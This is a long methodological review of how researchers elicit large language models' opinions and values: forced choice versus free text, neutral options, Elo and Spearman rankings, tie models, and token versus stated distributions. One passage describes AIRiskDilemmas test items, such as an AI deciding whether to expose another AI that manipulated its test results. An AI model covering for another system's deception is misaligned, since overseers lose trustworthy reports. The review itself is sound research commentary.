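People rarely send chatbots multiple-choice surveys, as Röttger and colleagues point out, but users do sometimes ask for a short verdict. Someone may ask whether spanking a child is wrong and add "yes or no", and the forced answer is then close to what that person would read. A forced "agree" is evidence only of how the model responds when someone insists on a verdict. This fits the researchers' advice to make local claims about a model's opinions instead of global ones. Claims about its default views need a prompt that lets it decline.

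Researchers still use the forced format, partly to save computation. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it on the grounds that free text would take too much computation for a study with millions of replies, and adds that models lean the same way on many political tests. If those tests also force a choice, though, their agreement can't show that the lean is independent of the format. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reads first-token probabilities and averages over both option orders, which deals with order effects but still assigns every model an opinion on every proposition.

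Essays give more independent evidence. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each proposition and rated the essays on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Most models still scored as economically left-wing and socially liberal. GPT-5-mini, for instance, scored −6.2 on economics and −6.3 on social questions. GPT-4o was near the centre on economics (−0.4) and liberal on social questions (−3.2). The four-option format therefore can't be the only source of the left lean, although it may well affect how large the lean is.

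### A more favourable result

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The questions cover more than 300 topics, both controversial (such as euthanasia) and uncontroversial (such as Thanksgiving). Many are moral, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. The main models had at least 34 billion parameters and included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o.

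For multiple choice, they read the first-token probabilities of the options, which were shown in random order. For free text, they asked the model to "give me arguments about the following question" in one paragraph. Unlike Röttger and colleagues, they didn't ask it to take a stance. Llama 3 then judged which answer the paragraph leaned towards.

They found the models relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions, translations and the two formats. On paraphrases and related questions, large models were about as consistent as the human participants, or more consistent. The models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3 was perfectly consistent on women's rights, but on euthanasia its inconsistency was about .4, on a scale where a complete reversal between two answers scores about .46.

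The figures Moore and colleagues discuss for the two formats mostly measure consistency within each one. For most models, answers to related questions were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice, with the largest gap in a Japanese model from Stability AI. These figures don't show whether the two formats agree with each other, since a model could support euthanasia in every multiple-choice answer and oppose it in every paragraph. Moore and colleagues also compared the formats directly and judged the result relatively consistent.

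Much of the conflict with Röttger and colleagues may come from the yardstick. If a model reversed its answer completely on a third of the questions and kept it on the rest, its average inconsistency would be about .15. Moore and colleagues' human participants averaged .29 across related questions, and Llama 3 averaged .19. A model could therefore change sides as often as GPT-3.5 and Mistral did and still look consistent by comparison. (They didn't ask people for free text, so there is no human figure for a change of format.)

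Moore and colleagues also tested larger models, included topics on which hardly anyone disagrees, and asked questions instead of presenting slogans. On their controversial American topics, "yes" meant support in about 65% of cases and opposition in most of the others, so a bias towards "yes" would partly cancel out in their topic scores. Their result is a good reason not to assume that every model's answers change with the format, especially on uncontroversial items. But an average over thousands of questions gives little assurance that a model will answer a particular moral item the same way in every format.

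### Removing the options step by step

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested four ways of answering general value surveys, with varying degrees of constraint. It used ten questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered as a married, middle-aged man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They chose from the printed options or the reversed options, wrote a reply with a clear stance, or wrote whatever they liked. The study then compared the answers with survey results from each country.

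They conclude that models match people better with fewer constraints. For the World Values Survey questions in English, scored with partial credit for near misses, one of the two free-text formats gave the best match in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. These included all five American combinations but only five of the ten for Germany and Bangladesh, which is what chance would give with two formats of each kind. DeepSeek-R1 matched the German answers best with the printed options (89%, against 62% and 75% in free text). Ten questions are also too few to establish much about any single combination.

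Removing the options also changed the questions. Survey respondents rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, while in the free-text version, models gave an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone who would choose 7 should disagree with that statement. A shift in answers between the formats may therefore come from the word "always", and the same problem would arise with any moral item reworded from a rating into a statement.

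Only free text produced replies that fitted no option. These made up about 5% to 7% of the German and American answers and none of the Bangladeshi ones, and mostly concerned abortion and the importance of God. Kabir and colleagues suggest that this reflects the value Germans and Americans place on personal choice. That is possible, since the rate differed by country, but some of the replies were the usual statement that an AI has no opinions, which is unlikely to reflect German or American values.

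### Does the length of the answer matter?

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found that the length of free text also matters. They used 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions linked to values such as honesty or privacy. Five families of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first chose an action. A ranking method designed for players in team games then estimated how strongly each model favoured each value, treating the values linked to the chosen action as the winning team.

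For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments had a position of 0.2. A lower average position across the dilemmas meant a stronger preference.

Preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though somewhat better after instruction tuning and similar training. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other more than either did with lists of five. Part of the mismatch between short and long answers must come from the scoring, because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. A person might choose honesty in a dilemma and still begin by acknowledging the case for privacy. Some models also ordered arguments inconsistently when they answered the same prompt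 repeatedly, which limits how well their long answers could match anything else. Comparing lists of different lengths avoids the difference in tasks, so it is better evidence that length itself affects the result.

### Sorting free text into "agree" and "disagree"

The studies differ in how they sorted the free text and how they checked the sorting.

| Study | Model that sorted the texts | Categories | Check |
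|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | agree, disagree, neither | 99% and 100% correct on 200 hand-labelled texts |
| Wright and colleagues | Mistral 7B | the test's four options, or none | 87% correct on a hand-labelled test set |
| Azzopardi and Moshfeghi | GPT-3.5 | five-point scale, or refusal | 90.3% agreement with people on 248 essays, counting only the side taken |
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-4o | the survey's options, or unclassifiable | 95.7% correct on 200 replies |
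| Moore and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | mainly supports or opposes | substantial agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus |

The near-perfect result in the first row is partly due to the prompt, which required a clear stance and so made the texts easy to classify. Wright and colleagues had to classify texts written without that instruction, and into more categories. Letting the model hedge will produce more natural answers but also more classification errors.

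Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than a check against people, because the models may share a mistake. When Kabir and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with their own, the two differed mostly on God, homosexuality and abortion. GPT-4o readily gave hedged replies a number from 1 to 10, while the human readers often found that no number fitted. The classifier can thus turn a hedged reply on a moral item into the kind of definite opinion that the open format was meant to avoid. A "neither" category reduces the problem if the researcher reports how often the classifier used it.

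Researchers who want to simulate public opinion have begun to argue for free text despite these difficulties. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any open text. They argue that fixed options hide minority views and reasons nobody thought to list. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* drops the agree/disagree step. It identifies values such as duty or independence in texts by people and by models, and compares how often each value appears. This works for comparing cultures, but a text can mention duty often while arguing against it, so a count of values can't replace an answer to a particular moral question.

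## Pairwise value choices with and without a neutral option

Free-text answers let a model hedge, as in the unforced replies to the Political Compass Test, but someone then has to classify the hedges. A smaller change is to keep the listed options and add a neutral one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tried this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (not the 2025 paper of the same title on scoring answer tokens). Adding the neutral option changed how often the models took a side and how well two rankings of the same model's values agreed.

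### Sixteen values, in the abstract and in dilemmas

The materials come from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which condenses the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI into 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity. In the abstract part, a model chooses between two values with no context. Every pair appears in both orders and in five wordings, which makes 1,200 questions.

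The other part is AIRiskDilemmas, 3,000 scenarios written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which an AI system chooses between two actions. In one scenario, the system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude also listed the values behind each action. For example, exposing the deception might represent truthfulness, while keeping quiet might represent protection and care. Chiu and colleagues call the abstract answers *stated preferences* and the choices in dilemmas *revealed preferences*, although both are answers to written questions.

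Mahajan and colleagues ran both parts with two options and then with four. The added options let a model answer either that the two sides are equal, or that it depends or the model cannot decide. They ran all models at temperature 0 and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the replies.

### From wins to a ranking

In the abstract part, a value's score is its *win rate*, the share of its decided comparisons that it won. The dilemmas need something more elaborate because an action usually has several values behind it. When a model picks an action, the values behind it win and the values behind the other action lose. These results feed into *Elo ratings*, a system from chess. In its standard form, a value with rating $R_A$ has this expected score against one with rating $R_B$:

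$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the contest, value A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is A's expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the step. If two values both start at 1,000 and $K$ is 32, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. A value gains more from beating a higher-rated value than a lower-rated one. The researchers keep only the final ranking, from 1 to 16.

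*Spearman's rank correlation* compares two such orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$, and $n$ is the number of values, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation between two rankings is 1 when their orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values will have a correlation beyond ±.5 about one time in twenty. With forced choices in both parts, Chiu and colleagues found correlations of −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are well within the range of chance, so they show a lack of agreement rather than a reversal of priorities.

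### How coin flips become priorities

Suppose a model has no preference among honesty, care and privacy, and in effect flips a coin whenever it has to choose:

| Pair | Forced answer | Answer with a neutral option |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty or care | Honesty | Equal |
| Honesty or privacy | Honesty | Equal |
| Care or privacy | Care | Equal |

The forced answers give win rates of 100% for honesty, 50% for care and 0% for privacy, which is a strict order. A model with no preferences that chose at random in each of the three pairs would still have a 75% chance of producing a strict order. Six of the eight possible outcomes are strict orders, and the other two are cycles, such as honesty over care, care over privacy and privacy over honesty.

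This chance result then affects the correlation. If the dilemmas rank the values in the order honesty, privacy, care, the rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/24 = .5. If the third coin had landed the other way, $\rho$ would have been 1.

Even with many questions, chance alone can produce a ranking of values. In the full design, each value takes part in 150 abstract comparisons. If every choice were a coin flip, the 16 win rates would typically range from about 43% to 57%, and ranking them would hide how close they were. Repeating the experiment at temperature 0 would only reproduce the same accidental ranking.

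One way to check whether forced choices are random is to count cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models make forced choices between outcomes as varied as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips, so these models were clearly not choosing at random every time. But many of those outcomes differ enormously in importance, whereas the 16 values are all things a developer wants, so near-ties should be more common among them.

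Mazeika and colleagues also argue that a forced format can record indifference. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever was listed first. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the $3,000 answers into an even split, which is the right result for an indifferent model. They call "always pick A" a learned strategy for expressing indifference, but an ordinary letter bias that matters only when the model has no strong preference would produce the same answers. Averaging works under either explanation, as long as the researcher keeps the even split and doesn't convert it into ranks.

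### What the neutral options changed

When neutral answers were available, models chose them in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. Qwen3 8B, for example, mostly answered "depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still usually picked an action, but Mistral's 8B models gave neutral answers almost every time.

The fixed order of the options may have inflated these figures. "Equal" was always option C and "depends" option D, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine models they tested favoured the last option in a list.

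Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers from the rankings and then compared three set-ups:

| Options in abstract part | Options in dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four | Two | Markedly higher across models; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four | Four | Near zero or negative for many models |

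They attribute the rise in the second row to models answering "equal" where they would otherwise have picked at random, so that the remaining comparisons reflect stronger preferences. This filtering seems to work better for more capable models. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, the correlation in this set-up rose with capability ($\rho$ = .58), but it did not in the other two set-ups.

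A change in wording may also be part of the explanation. Chiu and colleagues' original questions include "Which is a more important value to you", while the four-option questions ask which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is much closer to the choice in a dilemma. Mahajan and colleagues describe their two-option baseline as a reproduction of the original protocol. If it kept the original wording, some of the rise from .2 to .7 could come from the new wording. Running the new questions with only two options would separate the effect of the wording from that of the added options.

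The drop in the third row comes from too few usable choices, not a clash of values. A model that answers neutrally in 98% of the dilemmas leaves 60 choices from which to rank 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models above 99%, but a ranking from so few choices is still mostly noise. Noise pushes the correlation toward zero, so a value near zero is very weak evidence about those models' priorities.

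### Lives in different countries

A neutral option had an even starker effect in a test of one of Mazeika and colleagues' best-known results. They had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another. They used 11 countries, presented each pair in both orders and repeated everything three times.

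One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly .50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other version used a four-point scale with no midpoint, and the countries' scores formed a hierarchy.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding doesn't replicate when the model can express indifference. Their experiment supports a somewhat narrower claim, because it compared two rating scales rather than a two-way choice with and without a third option. It also averaged the ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates between lives from fitted utility curves. The four-point version reproduced the general finding that the scores are unequal, but unequal scores don't establish that the countries were in the same order.

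The unanimous "No preference" answers show that GPT-4o won't rank nationalities when it has a neutral option. The forced ranking could reflect either random choices or a weak but real leaning, since both would give unequal averages. Testing whether the same order recurs under different conditions can help tell them apart. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' country preferences shift with the deployment context, which counts against treating any one forced ranking as a fixed property of the model.

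### Is a neutral answer an evasion?

There is still a good case for forcing the choice, because a neutral option would let a model avoid a decision that it would have to make in deployment. In one of Chiu and colleagues' scenarios, an AI writing teacher finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, but its instructions cover only technical feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. A deployed system in that position can't answer "depends", because returning the essay with comments on its grammar is already a decision. "No preference" between two nationalities is also such an obviously acceptable answer that a model could have learned to give it regardless of how it behaves elsewhere.

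*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which of two conflicting sources models believe, which is a factual matter rather than a moral one. After the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and rotated its position, 11 of 13 models kept the same hierarchy of sources. This result would be expected if neutral answers only hid preferences, because the preferences should then still appear in the remaining answers.

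The results on social bias in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* are mixed, although the paper concludes that a neutral option makes little difference overall. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, ten models chose the neutral option at most 20% of the time, and their preferences barely changed. On BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, they chose it at least 80% of the time, and the preference in their remaining answers shrank in nine of the ten models, in one case from 34 points to 5 on a scale of 100. So when a model often chooses the neutral option, the preference it shows without that option may well be weak.

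Models don't always choose a neutral option when they are offered one. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them flip a coin instead. People used the coin flip in most scenarios, while the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models. The high neutrality rates in Mahajan and colleagues' study therefore depend on the models, the items and the wording of the neutral option, not on a general reluctance to choose between people or values.

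Excluding neutral answers is also a problem, because the model's answers then determine which comparisons count. Suppose a model gives neutral answers to every comparison involving care except one, where it chooses care over creativity. It chooses truthfulness over creativity, learning and adaptability, but justice over truthfulness. Care has a win rate of 100% and truthfulness 75%, so care ranks higher, although the model never chose it over truthfulness. Even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48.2% of the abstract questions, so the .7 for Llama 3.1 405B is based on at most 52% of them. Another model's ranking may be based on quite different pairs, which makes it harder to interpret comparisons between models.

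### Keeping the ties

Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers because widespread ties would have left no full ranking to correlate, but they recommend that future studies model neutrality explicitly. Statistical methods for this are more than fifty years old. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points to several, including one that Davidson published in 1970. It gives each option a strength $\pi$ and adds a parameter $\nu$ for how readily the respondent declares a tie:

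$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

With the tie parameter $\nu=2$, two equally strong values tie half of the time. If one value is four times as strong as the other, it wins 4 times in 9, ties 4 times in 9 and loses 1 time in 9. A tie is therefore evidence that two values are close in strength, and a language model that always answers "equal" is assigned equal strengths for all values rather than being left without a ranking.

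A neutral answer can mean "equal" or "depends". A model might call creativity and adaptability equal because neither matters much, and answer "depends" for privacy and care because each can be decisive in some situations. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* separates indifference from conflict for this reason. A single neutrality rate combines them, so a study should report the two answers separately.

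### Answering without a list

A researcher can also drop the answer options. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did this in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025) and found that models moved from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer faced a binary choice. If so, a ranking from forced pairs overstates how much models prioritize protective values in the replies users read.

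The freedom to answer openly may be only part of the cause. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' ratings on an abstract value questionnaire with their forced choices in concrete conflicts. Personal and relational values also rose in priority in the conflicts, while abstract, system-oriented values fell. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance. These models were still choosing from a list, so a concrete situation can shift priorities towards personal values without giving the model more freedom to answer.

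## Eight ways of producing an answer, checked against human respondents

Extraction methods meant to predict people's answers can be compared by checking their predictions against real answers. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods on four political surveys, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. The models had to predict the answers of respondents described in the prompt, so the scores measure how well each method predicts people, not how well it describes a model's own views.

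Three of the surveys asked people how they had voted: 4,270 Americans in 2016, 1,976 Germans in 2017 and 6,771 Germans in 2025. The fourth, which is the closest to a moral questionnaire, asked 500 Americans seven Pew questions about social and cultural change, answered on a five-point Likert scale. The models were three sizes of Llama 3, three of OLMo 2 and two of Qwen3. The Qwen3 models count twice because they ran both with and without reasoning.

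### The eight procedures

| Method | What the model writes | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | The most probable option | Probability of each option's first token |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | The same |
| Answer prefix | The same, after "My answer is" | Probabilities at the next token |
| Restricted choice | One option in a fixed format | That option |
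| Restricted reasoning | Reasoning, then one option, in a fixed format | That option |
| Verbalised distribution | A probability for every option, in a fixed format | Those probabilities |
| Open-ended classification | Free text, which the same model then sorts into an option | That option |
| Open-ended distribution | The same free text, for which the model then gives a probability per option | Those probabilities |

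The fixed format is JSON, which stores data in named fields. Under restricted choice, a complete reply looks like `{"answer_option": "Trump"}`. At each step the software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid reply. In restricted reasoning, the "reasoning" field has to come before the answer, because otherwise the model could only use it to justify a choice already made.

A verbalised distribution has one numeric field per option. The format ensures that every option gets a number, but not that the numbers add up to 1, so Ahnert and colleagues rescaled them.

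Blocking tokens one at a time can change the answer when options begin with the same word. Suppose a model gives "Agree" a probability of .30, "Disagree" .25, "Strongly agree" .25 and "Strongly disagree" .20. "Strongly" then has a probability of .45 as the first token. Greedy decoding picks it, continues with "agree" and returns "Strongly agree", although "Agree" was the more probable answer. The first-token method can't distinguish the two "Strongly" options. Giving each option its own letter avoids both problems but brings back label bias.

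In open-ended classification, the second prompt asks whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one option, and if so which. The reply format provides no way to answer that the text favours none of them, even though the question allows for that possibility.

### Predicting individuals

Ahnert and colleagues scored the predictions with the *macro-averaged F1*. For each option, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right, and recall is the share of the people who chose it that the model found. F1 combines them, and the macro average gives every option equal weight:

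$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If 90 of 100 people say yes, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time, but its macro-averaged F1 is only .47 because it scores 0 on "no".

Restricted choice beat the first-token method by .148 on the American vote, .242 on the 2017 German vote and .218 on the 2025 German vote. On the Likert survey, its lead was .015, which was not statistically significant. Restricted reasoning did best on that survey, with a gain of .052.

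These gains come from a regression, which also estimates a score for each combination of model and method. The table gives the estimates for Llama 3.1 8B with the options written out in full. For comparison, shuffling the human answers among the respondents would give an F1 of about 1 divided by the number of options.

| Survey | Shuffled human answers | First token | Restricted choice | Restricted reasoning |
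|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vote 2016 (3 options) | .33 | .34 | .49 | .48 |
| German vote 2017 (9 options) | .11 | .04 | .28 | .26 |
| German vote 2025 (10 options) | .10 | .05 | .27 | .25 |
| Likert survey (5 options) | .20 | .11 | .12 | .16 |

On the German surveys, the first-token method did worse than shuffling, which means that much of the gain from restricted choice comes from avoiding a near-total failure. On the Likert survey, this model stays below the shuffled level with all three methods, and even the best model, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, reaches only about .25 with restricted reasoning. The methods ranked on the Likert survey hardly predicted individuals at all, so their ranking is weak guidance for moral scales.

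Invalid replies, which counted as wrong, explain some of the first-token method's poor results, especially with reasoning models. They are unlikely to explain all of the poor results, because blocking the invalid tokens added only .051 on the German survey of 2017, compared with .242 for restricted choice. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that a request for a formatted answer resembles the tasks used in instruction tuning. With larger models, the first-token method could come close to the others.

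### Agreement between layouts

Each question appeared in four layouts, with the options in full or labelled with letters, and in the original or reversed order. To measure how well a method's answers agreed across the four, Ahnert and colleagues used *Fleiss's kappa*, which corrects the observed agreement $P_o$ for the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

If two layouts give the same answer 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is .6.

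For the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was .27 with first-token probabilities, .74 with restricted choice and .76 with open-ended classification. Blocking invalid tokens raised the first-token figure to .53. Ahnert and colleagues attribute the low agreement to preferences for particular options, such as a bias toward the option labeled A.

This is the part of the study most likely to carry over to describing a model, since it involves no human answers. But the advantage depends on size. Among models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method exceeded .34, and first-token probabilities had the highest figure. (The averages leave out runs with more than 10% invalid answers, which may flatter the first-token method.)

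### Predicting groups

Predicting the most likely answer for each person can misrepresent the group. Suppose 100 people have the same description, and 60 of them agree with a statement. The best single guess for each person is "agree", which is right 60 times but predicts that nobody disagrees. A model that writes "agree 60%, disagree 40%" for each person matches the group's split exactly, and its top answer is still right 60 times.

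Verbalised distributions matched groups best on three of the four surveys, while the open-ended distribution was slightly better on the German vote of 2025. In *QSTN*, several of the same researchers repeated the group comparison using the total variation distance, with restricted choice as the reference. On the Likert survey, verbalised distributions were closer to the human answers than restricted choice by .168, and first-token probabilities were closer by .049. On the German votes, first-token probabilities were further away than restricted choice, by .147 and .194. Restricted choice is therefore a good default for guessing one person's vote, but a poor one for estimating the spread of a group's Likert answers.

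The prompts favoured the verbalised method, though. In the token-probability methods, the model was told to respond with "the most probable answer option", whereas in the verbalised method it was told to give a probability for each option. A model that followed the first instruction perfectly would put all its probability on the most common answer, even if it could accurately estimate how divided people were.

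### Knowing a distribution and answering from it

The verbalised method comes from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), in which Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had models predict the answers of whole groups instead of individuals. They found that models could describe a group's opinions better than they could imitate them, whether through token probabilities or a sequence of sampled answers. They call this difference the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, cautions that this result and that of Ahnert and colleagues differ in their units of comparison and their objectives.

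The gap also appears in *BehaviorBench* (2026), where most general-purpose models matched people more closely when they stated a distribution than when the researchers sampled them repeatedly. Models built to imitate human behaviour were the exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the distribution.

A stated distribution can also contradict the model's own answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three models' stated percentages with their token probabilities on World Values Survey questions, telling the models to answer for a particular country. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one with the highest token probability. The two differed about as often when the prompt named no country.

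The top answers from the stated percentages and the token probabilities were about equally close to people's, but the stated percentages matched the spread of human answers better. On the normalised entropy scale, where 1 is an even split, human answers averaged .77, the stated percentages .83 to .87, and the token probabilities .17 to .51.

Stated distributions are thus a little too even, so they most resemble populations that are evenly divided, as with the base models in the census experiment. When no country was named, OLMo 3.1 32B's percentages were closer to Mongolia's answers than to those of any other country or region but one, out of 66, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's nearly even answers.

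They propose mixing the two distributions, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$D=w\,D_{\text{token}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

If the token probabilities are .90 for "agree" and .10 for "disagree", while the model states 40% and 60%, the mixture with $w=.3$ gives "agree" .55. The top answer is again the one the model would give, with a more realistic spread. Over six models and three opinion datasets, fitted weights raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance to human answers grew from 28.8 to 33.8 percentage points. The mixture is a reasonable compromise for simulating people, but it adds little to a description of a model on a moral item, because the stated percentages are about other people.

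### Where the first token is after reasoning

For reasoning models, Ahnert and colleagues took the token probabilities after the reasoning. By then the model may have already reached an answer, in which case the probabilities show only how likely it is to repeat that answer.

Let $r$ stand for one possible piece of reasoning about the prompt $x$. The probability of answer $a$ is an average over all of them:

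$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose a model reasons about a dilemma before answering. Its reasoning favours "agree" in 60% of runs and opposes it in 40%, and the model then follows its conclusion with a probability of .98. The overall probability of "agree" is about .60, but the first-token probability of "agree" in a single run will be either .98 or .02. The first-token method therefore no longer works with one run, and researchers have to generate the reasoning many times to estimate the .60.

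Research on models that judge other models' replies has found similar results. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning often concentrates the probabilities of the possible scores so much that the mean score is close to the most likely one.

Reasoning didn't consistently improve the predictions in Ahnert and colleagues' experiment. Switching it on lowered Qwen3 32B's estimated F1 by .031 to .058 on the three votes and raised it by .036 on the Likert survey. Qwen3 8B showed a similar pattern, except that its score on the American vote did not change. These estimates average over all eight methods, and the token-probability methods often failed with reasoning models, so some of the losses may come from invalid readings. The gain on the Likert survey is consistent with restricted reasoning's small lead on that survey. Ahnert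 and colleagues cite earlier findings that step-by-step reasoning helps mostly with mathematics and logic, and add that they tested only these two models' default reasoning.

Another, more specific reason may be that a model can exaggerate a difference between groups after reasoning about it. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), reasoning fairly consistently helped a small OLMo model match human distributions but did not do the same for Claude 3.5, which sometimes exaggerated one difference in this way. A model that has just written a paragraph on why conservatives value tradition could easily overstate how many of them would tick "strongly agree".

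Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly, although their data were about shoppers. They asked a model whether a customer would, for example, redeem a coupon. In one condition, they immediately read the probability of "YES" relative to "NO". In the other, they let the model reason for two to four sentences, stopped it, added the same request for YES or NO and read the same two tokens. The immediate reading ranked customers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons.

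Models fine-tuned on customer data had the largest gaps, up to 14.5 points in how often they gave a higher rank to a customer who acted than to one who didn't. For the untuned Qwen3.5 27B, which is more like the models in questionnaire studies, the immediate reading was 2.2 points worse on one task and 2.5 and 3.9 points better on two others. The procedure would suit a moral item well, because it shows how much reasoning changes the answer to the same question.

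### Moral scenarios and family values

The clearest test on moral material is in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used 144 short moral scenarios, half of them newly written, which 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). It also used 38 questions about moral values from a 32-country survey on family and gender roles. The aim was again to predict people's answers, this time the whole spread of them.

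The common method is repeated sampling. Dillion and colleagues sampled 500 answers per scenario at temperature 1 and compared this with asking for the distribution directly. In one prompt, they asked for the probability that participants would choose each of the nine ratings. In another, they asked only for the standard deviation of people's ratings, which they combined with an estimated mean to draw a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale. In a longer prompt, they also asked about the curve's shape, including whether it had two peaks. Finally, they averaged the stated probabilities with the bell curve. The table gives the total variation distance from the human ratings, so lower is better.

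| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | .54 | .61 | .65 | .63 |
| Stated proportions | .27 | .38 | .47 | .55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | .30 | .34 | .32 | .37 |
| Mean, standard deviation and shape | .40 | .46 | .46 | .43 |
| Average of proportions and bell curve | .27 | .31 | .35 | .39 |

Stated proportions worked well for GPT-5 but not for every model. Qwen3 gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, even with a second attempt. Dillion and colleagues had asked for JSON in the prompt without blocking other tokens, and blocking them would have prevented at least the incomplete replies. On a measure that accounts for how far off the ratings are along the scale, the proportions from Qwen3 and GPT-3.5 did worse than repeated sampling.

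A mean and a standard deviation are easier to state, but the bell curve they define has only one peak. If half the participants chose −4 and half chose 4, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 4, so the curve would be highest at 0, which nobody chose. This matters most for contested issues, where the spread of opinion is interesting.

The comparison on the scenarios is flawed because the prompt for repeated sampling asked the model to rate the scenario, while the other prompts asked how a sample of people would respond. Part of the gap between .54 and .27 for GPT-5 may therefore come from the difference between one respondent's view and a population's. Repeated sampling had the worst scores, but it is the only method in the table built from the model's own ratings, which matters to anyone who wants to describe the model.

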